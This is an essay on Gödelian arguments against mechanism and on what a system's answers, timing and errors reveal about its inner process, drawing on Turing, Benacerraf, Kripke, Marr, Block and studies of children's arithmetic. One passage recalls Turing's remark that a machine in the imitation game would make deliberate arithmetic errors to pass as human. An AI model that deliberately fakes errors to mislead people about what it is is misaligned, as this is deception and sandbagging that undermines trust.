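In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 1967, republished 2003), the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf examined what Lucas would have to know for his argument to work. He began by warning that a theorem of logic has philosophical consequences only when combined with philosophical premises. If the combination leads to a contradiction, some premise is false, but it takes further argument to show which one.

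Benacerraf first questioned the phrase "produce as true". He imagined a machine called Maud. Gödel's theorem implies that neither Maud nor Lucas can derive the machine's Gödel sentence from its axioms by its rules. Lucas can derive the sentence in a stronger system, such as Maud's system with the sentence added as an axiom, but Maud can also prove that the sentence is a theorem of that stronger system. So Lucas needs a sense of "prove" that is not tied to any one system, and in which people prove only truths. This is roughly what Gödel had meant by absolutely provable. Benacerraf doubted that Lucas had explained such a sense, but granted it to him to see what would follow.

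Benacerraf wrote the reconstruction in the first person, but it is easier to follow with a named mathematician, say Anna. Let S be the set of statements that Anna can prove, and let S\* be the set of statements that follow logically from S. The two may differ, because some deductions are too long for her to carry out. S contains only truths, and only truths follow logically from truths, so S\* is consistent. Anna can follow this argument, so she can prove that S\* is consistent. She can also prove that any machine whose output lies within S\* is consistent. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, which applies only to formal systems, because nobody has yet assumed that S\* is the output of a machine.

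Now suppose that there is a machine W, described by its program, for which three things hold:

- (a) Anna can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- (b) Anna can prove that W's output lies within S\*.
- (c) W's output includes everything in S\*.

(In (a) and (b), "can prove" strictly means that the statement is in S\*.) Anna can prove that any machine whose output lies within S\* is consistent, so by (b) the statement that W is consistent is in S\*. She has W's program, so she can write the arithmetical statement Con(W). By (a), W's output includes basic arithmetic, and she can prove that for such a machine Con(W) is true exactly when W is consistent, so Con(W) is also in S\*. By (c), W then produces Con(W), and by the second incompleteness theorem W is inconsistent. Since W's output lies within S\*, S\* is inconsistent too, which contradicts Anna's initial proof that it is consistent.

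So no machine satisfies all three assumptions. Lucas concluded that (c) is false for every machine, so Anna can always prove something that the machine cannot. But the contradiction would also disappear if either of the other two assumptions were false. Anna might be unable to tell that W does basic arithmetic, though that would be odd. It is much easier to believe that she cannot prove that W's output lies within S\*. W might produce exactly the statements in S\*, but she would have to understand a program that has all her own mathematical powers to prove that it never produces any others. Anna may therefore be a machine without being able to find out which one she is.

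Anna's ignorance would go beyond failing to recognise herself, because the derivation requires (c) to be true but does not require her to know that it is. If someone gave her the program of a machine that matches her, without mentioning the match, she still could not prove both that the machine does arithmetic and that she can prove everything it produces. Benacerraf joked that if he was a Turing machine, his own nature barred him from obeying the injunction "know thyself". Gödel had come to much the same conclusion in his Gibbs lecture. Benacerraf added an exact list of what people would have to be able to prove for a contradiction to follow.

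Anna also needs W's program, and Benacerraf complained that Lucas overlooked this. If someone gave Lucas "a black box and told [him] not to peek inside", there would be no reason to think he could work out its program by watching its output, and without the program he could not construct its Gödel sentence. Even two machines with the same output can differ in what people can prove about them. Suppose one machine prints the theorems of F, and another does the same but stops if it is ever about to print "0 = 1". If F is consistent, both print the same list for ever. It is trivial to prove that the second machine never prints "0 = 1", but it may be very hard to prove this about the first.

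Benacerraf's appendix casts doubt on his own reconstruction as well as on Lucas's argument. It uses two principles from the reconstruction: whatever Anna can prove is true, and she can prove whatever she has derived. Gödel's method lets us construct a statement D that is true exactly when Anna cannot prove D. If she could prove D, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. She therefore cannot prove D, which means that D is true. But Anna can follow this reasoning herself and so derive D, which means she can prove it. This contradiction does not involve machines or either of the incompleteness theorems.

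Benacerraf hoped that the principles would survive in some restricted form, but he did not work one out. Logicians later did, and proved that under suitable restrictions Anna could consistently be a machine that does not know its own program. Lucas replied that he had deliberately avoided any absolute sense of "prove", and that truth has no exact definition. Even if so, his argument still needs principles about what a mind can see to be true, and the appendix shows that very natural ones can contradict each other.

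### Lucas's rejoinder

In *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 1968, republished 2003), Lucas protested that Benacerraf had reconstructed the wrong kind of argument. He called his argument "dialectical", meaning that it gives a way to refute each mechanist who names a particular machine, and said he had not meant it as a direct proof that minds are not machines. On this reading, Lucas does not have to prove that the machine is consistent. Anyone who claims that it is equivalent to him must already grant this, since an inconsistent machine would not be equivalent to him.

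If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, the machine is inconsistent and is not a model of a mind. If it can't, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove every statement, and its Gödel sentence is therefore true. Lucas can then assert this sentence, but the machine cannot. In 1990 he added that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer hasn't done his homework.

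This reasoning is valid as long as the mechanist's answer is true. But Lucas gets the crucial premise from the mechanist, while the machine gets no such help. If someone gave the machine the same information as an extra axiom, it could prove the Gödel sentence too. Lucas would object that a machine with an extra axiom is a different machine. But by that standard, Lucas after hearing the answer is also different from the Lucas the mechanist was trying to model. The mechanist also does not need to know the answer, because the mechanist thesis is that a matching machine exists, and one might exist even if no one could certify it.

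Putnam identified the faulty step in a discussion at MIT in 1967. Lucas can see that if F is consistent, G is true, but it does not follow that if F is consistent, Lucas can see that G is true. In the same way, anyone can see that if the number in a sealed envelope is six, it is even. But if the number is six, nobody can see that it is even until someone opens the envelope.

Lucas replied that only somebody else could make this objection. Putnam can say that F is consistent although Lucas cannot see that G is true. Lucas cannot say this about himself, because by saying that F is consistent he would grant the premise from which G follows. Lucas is right about what he can say, but a statement can be true of someone who cannot sensibly make it. For example, nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although this is true of anyone who hasn't noticed the rain.

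A well-known counter-example uses the same point. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a short reply to Lucas, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He is usually credited with a sentence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. He therefore cannot consistently assert it, which makes it true, and everyone else can assert it consistently. By the rules of Lucas's contest, everyone else has outdone him, yet nobody would conclude that their minds are of a different kind from his.

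The comparison is inexact because a Gödel sentence is about numbers and does not mention any speaker, whereas Whiteley's sentence is about Lucas and depends on the phrase "consistently assert", which has no precise definition. Whiteley's example still shows that someone can be unable to assert a truth that is obvious to others without having a lesser kind of mind, though it does not show that Lucas has a Gödel sentence of his own.

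Lucas also accused Benacerraf's mechanist of omega-inconsistency, which means claiming that some number has a property while being able to refute this for each particular number. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is an example. Lucas thought the mechanist was in a similar position, claiming that Anna is some machine although she can show of each machine that she is not that one. But Benacerraf's argument lets her show this only for machines whose output she can prove to lie within her own. Lucas assumed that once the mechanist names a machine, the claims about it can be checked and, if true, will be known to be true. Nothing guarantees this, and if Benacerraf's possibility is real, the claims about Anna's own program are true but she cannot prove them.

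In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis made a related objection. He granted that there is a body of arithmetic, which he called Lucas arithmetic, that no machine produces, but he saw no reason to think that Lucas could produce all of it. Lucas answered that he needs only one theorem that the machine does not produce. But the theorem he needs depends on the machine, so to win every contest he would have to recognise the right theorem for any machine the mechanist named.

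Krajewski proves that any mechanical method of finding, for every consistent machine, a statement that the machine never produces will give contradictory answers. Suppose that Lucas has a routine that takes any machine's program and, at least when the machine is consistent, returns such a statement. Another machine could run this routine on every program and print all the answers. If the answers were consistent with one another, this new machine would be consistent, so the routine, given the new machine's own program, would have to return a statement that the machine never prints. But the machine prints every answer the routine gives, so the answers must contradict one another. Lucas could avoid this by replying only to consistent machines, but no program can list exactly those machines, so he would be assuming from the start that he can do something that no machine can.

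By 1990 Lucas had accepted part of this. He agreed that a machine could also refute a particular machine, but he thought an intelligent person could get "the hang of" producing refutations in general without being able to write a program for it. He admitted that he could not prove this to a determined mechanist, and that his argument does not work against a machine whose inconsistency is too deep to come to light within a lifetime. To the suggestion that minds are such machines, he replied that if all minds are inconsistent, nobody can argue rationally for anything, including the mechanist thesis. This does not follow, because a hidden contradiction need not spoil arguments that make no use of it. Large computer programs contain errors, yet many still give correct answers in ordinary use.

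Lucas's remaining complaint was that Benacerraf's suggestion is empty, because telling people they are machines without saying which machines tells them nothing. But by Gödel's disjunction, if some machine matches the idealised mathematician, there are mathematical truths that even this mathematician can never prove, which is a substantial claim. Krajewski also describes how such a machine might arise, imagining robots on the Moon that evolve over many generations until one, Luke, happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Luke has a program, but nobody designed it and it is too intricate for anyone to analyse. If Luke tried to refute the claim that Lucas is a machine equivalent to him, he would be no better placed than Lucas to prove the consistency his argument needed.

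In 1990, Lucas returned to the black box and asked why, if he may not look inside, he should think it contains a machine rather than a person. If Luke and Lucas can prove the same theorems, an observer would need evidence other than a list of those theorems to settle the question.

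## 1950 to 1984: What a system's answers can tell about the process inside

By 1950 Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, but in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* Turing defied anyone to learn enough about it from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried.

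Turing was answering people who argued that a person cannot be a machine because nobody can write down complete rules for what a person will do. He pointed out that a search for such rules can fail even when they exist. If observation were sure to uncover the laws behind a system's behaviour, it should do so for a simple machine in a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", and he did not think it would for his program. At one reply every two seconds, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years. The program's inputs were sixteen-figure numbers, of which there are about 10¹⁶, so the observer would have tried fewer than two in every million.

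Even someone with many replies might be unable to predict the rest. If each of the 1,000 units of storage holds one binary digit, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs (about 10³⁰¹) would fit. Each reply would typically rule out all but a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates, so about twenty replies might contain enough information to predict the others. But nobody could search through 10³⁰¹ programs. In 1984 the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build short programs whose replies nobody could feasibly distinguish from random numbers, let alone predict. Their proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

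Turing asked only for predictions, and someone who could make them might still not know how the program worked. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the inputs 1 to 5, so an observer might guess that it repeats its input. But it answers 126 to the input 6. It computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the long product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. An observer who finds this formula will correctly predict 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. Yet the program might finish by adding 2n and subtracting n, where the observer's formula just adds n. The observer could never tell from the answers, which would be the same either way. Any program can be padded with steps that cancel out, so every computable function has infinitely many programs.

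Flanagan thought that both descriptions should count as good explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output, and he is right if the aim is to find out how the computer works. To find that out, an observer has to infer the function from a finite list of answers and then the program from the function, and both inferences are uncertain.

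### From a few answers to a rule

In 1956 Edward Moore of Bell Labs studied how much an experimenter can learn about a machine with finitely many internal states just by sending in signals and watching what comes out. Turing's 1950 paper describes a simple machine of this kind. A wheel with three positions turns by one position every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. When the lever is released, an observer sees the lamp go off, off, on, over and over.

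A wheel with six positions, and the lamp lit in two opposite ones, would produce the same pattern, and no experiment with the lever and lamp could tell the two wheels apart. Another wheel might have a hidden counter that turns the lamp off permanently after a million clicks. Only an experiment longer than a million clicks could reveal it. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a longer experiment.

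A counter that runs to a million needs about a million states, so it helps to know how many states the machine can have. If the observer knows that there are at most three, a minute with the lever and lamp is enough to predict the wheel's behaviour from then on. Moore proved that a known limit on the number of states makes this possible in general, provided the machine can get from any state to any other, so that no experiment can put a state permanently out of reach. The observer learns how the machine will behave but not how it is built. With a limit of six, for instance, they could not tell whether the wheel had three positions or six.

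The experiments can also take too long to carry out. A combination lock opens for only one sequence, and each extra digit multiplies the number of sequences to try by ten. Turing estimated that the number of possible states of the Manchester computer had about 50,000 digits, and knowing a limit that large does not help in practice.

E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 what a learner could work out from examples (his abstract is reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). He defined a language as a set of strings of symbols. The learner receives one piece of information at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess, though it need not know that it has reached that point. Gold compared learning from a "text", which lists only strings that belong to the language, with learning from an "informant", which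 presents strings of both kinds and labels which belong. He found that learners can identify a very broad class of languages, the context-sensitive ones, from an informant. They cannot identify even all the regular languages, those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, from a text.

Sets of numbers show why a text is not enough. Suppose the hidden set is either some finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers. A teacher repeats 0 until the learner guesses that the set contains only 0, then adds 1 until the learner guesses 0 and 1, then adds 2, and so on. A learner who can identify every finite set must eventually make each of these guesses, so it never stops changing its guess, even though the teacher is listing all the whole numbers. If the learner instead settles on "all whole numbers" at some stage, it will be wrong if the teacher adds no new numbers after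 that. An informant avoids the problem by also saying what is not in the set, for example that 7 is not.

Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists used Gold's theorem to argue that children have an innate restriction on the grammars they consider. They reasoned that if children hear only correct sentences, and nobody tells them which sentences are wrong, something innate must stop them from settling on too permissive a grammar. Johnson notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows. It implies that correct sentences alone are enough only if the learner begins with a restricted range of candidate grammars, but not that this restriction is innate or special to language.

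A child learning to add is closer to having an informant, because someone who learns that 12 + 5 is 17 also learns that it is not 18. A learner could go through a list of programs, each of which always gives an answer, and keep guessing the first one that fits every sum so far. If addition is on the list, each wrong program before it will eventually fail on some sum, and the learner will settle on a program that adds correctly. But the learner can never be certain that the next sum won't contradict the current guess.

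Saul Kripke turned this kind of surprise into a philosophical puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person did before this one fits both meanings. The sceptic asks why they shouldn't answer 5 if they want to use "plus" as they did before.

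Moore's experimenter cannot look inside the machine, but Kripke let the person consult everything about their own past, including their thoughts, and asked what in it makes 125 the right answer. Kripke argued that it is not enough for the person to have been disposed to say 125 all along, because a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A function that matched all their dispositions would include the mistakes, and an observer can call them mistakes only after deciding that the person is adding.

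Kripke thought the same problem arose for machines. A real adding machine wears out and jams, so its behaviour fits its program only if we ignore the breakdowns. To know what counts as a breakdown, we have to know what the machine is supposed to do. Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion also depends on knowing this.

Quus is less of a problem than it seems for someone investigating how a person calculates. The most obvious way to compute quus is to compare each number with 57 before adding. That comparison would take time and could go wrong, so it might have detectable effects even when both numbers are below 57. Looking for such effects can help an observer identify the process a person is using, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question about what makes one continuation of that process correct.

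### Two ways to add

Lookup tables are a good test of how much an observer can learn from evidence beyond the answers. One way to add two n-digit numbers is to look up the pair in a table. Each number has 10ⁿ possibilities, counting those that start with zeros, so the table needs 10²ⁿ entries. That is 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 10⁴⁰ for twenty-digit numbers. The school method goes column by column from the right. Each column has two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and each case requires knowing only which digit to write and whether to carry. Given 7, 8 and a carried 1, for example, one writes 6 and carries 1. These 200 facts are enough to add numbers of any length.

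If neither method makes errors, we can't tell them apart by their answers to twenty-digit sums, but we can by considering the limits on memory. The estimates of the brain's storage that Turing quoted in 1950 went up to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and the twenty-digit table has 10²⁵ times as many entries. It would also take too long to learn such a table one sum at a time. Somebody who learned a new sum every second for eighty years would learn about 2.5 billion, but there are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. So a person who can add any twenty-digit numbers someone else chooses is not using a full table.

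Timing is another kind of evidence. Longer numbers take longer to read whatever the method, so it is best to compare sums of equal length. Someone adding in columns has to carry five times in 55,555 + 66,666 and not at all in 22,222 + 33,333. If the answers come from a table, there is no obvious reason for either sum to take longer.

Ruling out the table still leaves many methods. A person might add the columns two at a time, which needs 20,000 facts but half as many steps, or work from the left and go back to correct earlier digits. Timing would exclude some methods, such as adding two twenty-digit numbers by counting up by ones from the larger, which would usually take about a trillion years at one count a second.

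Errors can be even more informative. In a sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the reply 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. In the hundreds column, 9 + 7 and a carried 1 make 17, so the digit should be 7. A person adding in columns who forgot that carry would get 16, write 6, and get every other digit right, which gives exactly 105,621.

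But the conversation comes from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Turing remarked that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine pretending to be a man therefore has to be slow and inaccurate, and Turing expected it to make mistakes deliberately. It could add correctly by any method and then change a digit. So delays and errors are good evidence about a process only if the system isn't producing them deliberately.

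### Competence and the cash register

Linguists had to decide how to treat errors before they could say what a speaker knows. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", in which the dog chased the cat and the cat bit the rat, but most people struggle to follow it. Chomsky attributed this to limited memory, not ignorance of the grammar. He also stressed that a grammar describes what speakers know, not the steps by which they produce or understand a sentence.

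The distinction is useful, but it can protect a theory from evidence. If someone's answer differs from what a theory of their competence predicts, the theory's defender can always call the answer a slip. Kripke thought that if his sceptic was right, linguists would have to reconsider the notion of competence, because it assumes there is a fact about which rule a person is following when they make a slip. Chomsky did not think the possibility of rival theories made the subject hopeless. Physicists also cannot rule out every theory that nobody has thought of yet, and they still take their best theory to describe something real.

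The neuroscientist David Marr gave a more detailed scheme in *Vision* (1982), and explained it with a cash register. His three levels of explanation cover what the register computes and why, how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. The register computes addition because of what shopping requires. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr argued that only addition meets these requirements. They would exclude quus, for instance, because 60 quus 0 is 5, so a customer could reduce a bill of 60 to 5 by adding an item that cost nothing.

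A cash register might represent numbers in Arabic or Roman numerals, and the choice affects which procedures are practical, since Roman numerals have no columns to carry between. A child and a register may both add from the right and carry, though the child uses neurons and the register uses electronics. What a system computes therefore does not determine which procedure it uses, and even knowing the procedure does not show what physically carries it out. The mechanist thesis belongs to the top level, the description of what is computed, since it concerns only which statements a mind can prove.

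### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, actual or possible, even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block's main example is a lookup table for conversation. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far, and replies with the next line. The machine will keep up a sensible conversation for the hour, but Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour do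 not count as intelligent, and he allowed that an intelligent system might process information differently from people.

The table would be far too big to build. Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English text carries about one bit of information, which gives roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible texts of only a thousand characters. Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. That is a fair answer, but it gives us no reason to worry that a good conversationalist we meet might be Block's machine, because its table, like the table of twenty-digit sums, is too big to build.

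*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, that what matters about Block's machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its processes. If the conversation runs past an hour, the machine behaves differently from a person because it has no replies left. Similarly, a table of twenty-digit sums has no entry for a twenty-one-digit number, but the carrying method still works. The table and the method therefore differ in competence, even if every sum that anyone tries is short enough for the table. Block could answer that people also stop eventually, and that the programmers could give the machine enough replies for a lifetime.

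### Trading representations against processes

Psychologists in the 1970s debated whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as sets of abstract statements, and hoped to settle the question by experiment. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle it, because a theorist can make up for a change in the representation by changing the processes that work on it.

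His proof starts with a model that encodes what a person sees as a representation, transforms it step by step, and turns the result into a response. A second model can encode the same input in any other format that preserves all the distinctions among the first model's representations, provided a program can translate in both directions. At each step, the second model translates its representation back into the old format, applies the first model's transformation, and translates the result into the new format. After every step it holds the translation of what the first model holds, so it ends with the same response after the same number of steps. If its basic operations are fast enough for each combined step to take as long as one of the original steps, the reaction times also match.

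Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros, which the mind rotates in small steps until it is upright. In Anderson's alternative, the mind stores statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with a number for the letter's orientation. It then changes that number in equally small steps. He thought that assuming a number changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns slowly. The second model does not need to translate back and forth here, because it can adjust the orientation directly.

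Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Addition is a simple example. In decimal notation, 4 + 8 requires a carry and 3 + 1 does not. In binary, 4 + 8 is 100 + 1000, which requires no carry, while 3 + 1 is 11 + 1, which requires two. If carries take time, a decimal adder will be slower on 4 + 8 and a binary adder will be slower on 3 + 1. The binary adder can match the decimal adder's timing only if it is given delays that have nothing to do with how it adds.

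Anderson accepted that such a model would be open to criticism. He thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have separate codes for words and pictures, but not what those codes are like. He also allowed that evidence from the brain could settle the matter. His theorem is correct, but how much it matters depends on the case. The two models of letter rotation are about equally simple, whereas the disguised binary adder is contrived, which gives psychologists good reason to reject it.

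Efficiency is a less reliable guide than simplicity. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people between one and six digits and, two seconds later, asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggested that they were checking the digits one at a time. The digit's position in the list made no difference, so they seemed to continue to the end even after finding it. If so, the brain does not always use the most efficient method, and nobody can assume that it does in arithmetic. The inference from Sternberg's times is open to question, since a process that compares all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, could produce similar results. Anderson mentions work by James Townsend on how hard it is to tell the two kinds of process apart.

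Anderson also thought that research should continue despite his result. A model with many equivalents can still be wrong, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all its equivalents. No model then fitted the existing data on imagery, and he thought it more worthwhile to find one that did than to argue about which of several hypothetical models was true.

### When two systems take the same steps

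In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted models of the mind to reach their answers by the same process as the mind ("strong equivalence"), not just to give the same answers ("weak equivalence"). To compare two processes, one has to know what counts as a single step. Turing had noted that in one operation, some machines can multiply two ten-digit numbers, while others can do only very simple things such as writing down 0. A program that takes three steps on the first kind of machine might take thousands on the second. Pylyshyn therefore held that a theory of a mental process must also describe the mind's "functional architecture", meaning its built-in operations and the formats they work on.

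By his test, people's beliefs and goals should not alter a built-in operation in ways that make sense given what they believe. He applied this test to mental imagery. People may turn an imagined object slowly because they know real objects take time to turn and are imagining watching one. The delay would then reflect their knowledge of objects rather than a built-in mechanism for rotating pictures. If telling people something different about the object changed their times accordingly, that would be evidence against such a mechanism.

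Once a theorist has proposed an architecture, timing can help them choose between programs. The absolute times matter less than the pattern, since a computer might add a million times faster than a person by the same method. If a program needs more steps for the problems that take people longer, that is some evidence that the program and people use the same procedure. Pylyshyn also treated people's reports of their intermediate results as evidence. Somebody who says "340, plus 68" while working out 17 × 24 is probably adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 rather than subtracting 17 from 17 × 25, although people can misdescribe their own thinking.

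Buller argues that timing can be relevant only if, in addition, each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state. If the brain carried out the same computational step by different physical processes on different occasions, there would be no reason to expect the step to take the same time on each occasion, and a count of the steps would not predict the total time. He concludes that research on mental procedures has to be done together with research on the brain. His condition may be too strong, because the argument needs only the times to be similar, not the physical processes. But it does show that anyone who counts steps has to assume that a step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. Experimenters can partly check this by seeing whether a step that appears in several tasks adds about the same time to each.

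All this evidence might still not reveal some differences between systems. Two systems could take corresponding steps in the same times, make the same errors and learn at the same rate, while one stored numbers in a code that only relabelled the other's. Anderson was inclined to call the distinction between such systems almost meaningless. A difference in how they would handle numbers too large for anyone to try would be more substantial, but no experiment could reveal it directly.

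Most of this evidence is unavailable in Gödelian arguments, because the idealised mathematician they describe usually has no memory limits, delays or errors. An observer uses these to tell whether a system looks up its answers in a table or works them out by a method. Without them, the observer has only a list of theorems, and Benacerraf had already pointed out that watching a black box's output does not reveal its program. To learn how people do mathematics, an investigator has to study real people, who forget carries and run out of time.

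## From 1972: Timing, errors and brain scans of people doing mathematics

First-graders get most small sums right, so their answers reveal little about how they add. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* reports an experiment in which children did the same sums on three days and were asked to answer as quickly as they could on the last two. By the third day they made too few errors to analyze systematically, so the study had to rely on response times.

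### Counting up

In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman used response times to compare several ways of adding by counting. They gave first-graders sums with totals up to 9, and the children pressed a button labelled with the answer. A child working out 3 + 6 could count out both numbers from zero, which takes nine steps, start at 3 and count up six, or start at 6 and count up three. If each step takes about the same time, which sums are slow depends on the method. Counting out both numbers takes nine steps for either 1 + 8 or 4 + 5, while starting from the larger number takes one step for 1 + 8 and four for 4 + 5.

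The children's answer times rose by about 0.4 seconds for each unit increase in the smaller number. Groen and Parkman inferred that children start from the larger number and count up by the smaller, which psychologists call the min model. The exceptions were doubles such as 3 + 3, which children answered quickly whatever their size, probably from memory.

Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only about 0.02 seconds per unit, which is faster than anyone can count. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and count only when memory fails. If an adult counted at the children's speed on one sum in twenty, the average time would rise by the same 0.02 seconds per unit. But the total predicted adults' times nearly as well as the smaller number did, so adults might instead take slightly longer to remember the answers to larger sums. Psychologists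 still disagree about how adults do even the smallest sums.

Studies in several countries, in both ordinary and special schools, supported the min model. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler timed young children doing sums and asked them after each one how they had worked it out. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. But the children said they had counted up from the larger number on only about a third of the trials. On the others they remembered the answer, counted out both numbers, broke the sum into easier ones or guessed, and most children used several of these methods. Siegler concluded that "the min model is wrong", as the children's times fitted it well on the trials where they reported counting up but poorly on the rest.

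Average response times can mislead when people use more than one method. Suppose a child counts up on one trial in three, taking 1.2 seconds a step, and otherwise answers from memory in a time that does not depend on the sum. The average time will rise by 0.4 seconds for each extra step, just as it would if the child always counted and took 0.4 seconds a step. Timing can still distinguish between methods that give the same answers, but only if the experimenter first separates the trials on which people used different methods.

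### Subtraction with a faulty rule

Many of the mistakes older children make in written subtraction are systematic. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, set out to explain why a student makes a particular mistake. They represented subtraction as a network of smaller procedures, such as borrowing from the next column. A researcher can replace one of these with a faulty version, or "bug", run the whole procedure on a computer for any subtraction problem, and compare its answers with the student's, digit by digit.

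A student who always borrows from the leftmost column, but otherwise subtracts correctly, will work out 365 − 109 as 166 instead of 256. The student can't take 9 from 5, so they borrow from the 3 instead of the 6. The 3 becomes 2 and the 6 stays the same. The units are then 15 − 9 = 6, the tens are 6 − 0 = 6, and the hundreds are 2 − 1 = 1.

The table compares this bug with two others. One student takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. Another borrows but forgets to reduce the column they borrowed from, unless it is the leftmost.

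| Procedure | 65 − 19 | 365 − 109 | 532 − 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 46 | 256 | 254 |
| Always borrow from the leftmost column | 46 | 166 | 164 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 54 | 264 | 346 |
| Reduce only the leftmost column | 46 | 266 | 264 |

A teacher who set only two-digit problems would mark three of these four students right every time. The answer 256 would rule out all three bugs, but it wouldn't show whether the student borrowed, counted up from 109 to 365, or took away 110 and added 1. The answer 166 is much harder to explain, because neither a correct method nor either of the other two bugs produces it without a slip. If the same student then writes 164 for 532 − 278, which is what the same bug produces, a coincidence is unlikely. Wrong answers are more informative than right ones because all correct procedures give the same answers, while faulty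 procedures often give different ones.

In 1980 Brown and VanLehn reported that diagnostic programs had analysed the work of thousands of students and helped to build a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. A year later Friend and Burton listed 110 basic errors, which can combine into many more. With so many to choose from, a researcher could explain almost any single wrong answer, so the real test of a diagnosis is whether it predicts the student's answers to new problems. These predictions sometimes fail because some students change from one bug to another between tests or even within one.

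Brown and VanLehn developed "repair theory" to predict which bugs students will have. In the theory, a student who has learned only part of a procedure improvises a repair when a problem requires a step they haven't learned. In a two-digit problem, the leftmost column is also the next column to the left, so practice on such problems can't teach a student which of the two to borrow from. According to the online summary *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a student facing a three-digit problem may change the rule to borrowing from the next column, which is correct, or may skip reducing that column, which produces the last bug in the table. If students choose different repairs on different occasions, that would also explain why their bugs change.

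In Turing's terms, a bug is an error of conclusion, because the student carries out a faulty procedure correctly. The missed carry in Turing's sample conversation might have been a slip that the person would not repeat. An observer needs to see answers to several problems to tell a bug from a slip.

### Two patients

A brain injury can impair one mathematical ability and spare another. *Approximate quantities and exact number words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) tested the theory that people use two systems for numbers. In this theory, a verbal system stores multiplication tables as memorised phrases and is important for exact calculation. The other system represents rough quantities without words, and people use it to subtract and estimate. If this is right, damage to either system should impair the tasks that rely on it.

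They tested two patients and 31 healthy people. BRI, a former secretary aged 45, had a dementia that impaired her language and mainly affected the left temporal and frontal parts of her brain. LEC, a retired midwife of 76, had had a bleed in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Each patient did 54 single-digit problems in each of several operations. BRI got 78% of the multiplications wrong but only 17% of the subtractions. LEC got 6% of the multiplications wrong, about the same as healthy people, and 19% of the subtractions.

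Because the patients showed opposite patterns, their difficulties cannot be explained only by one operation being harder than the other. In 60% of her wrong multiplications, BRI gave the sum instead, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. She could still read the numbers and add them, but could not retrieve the product.

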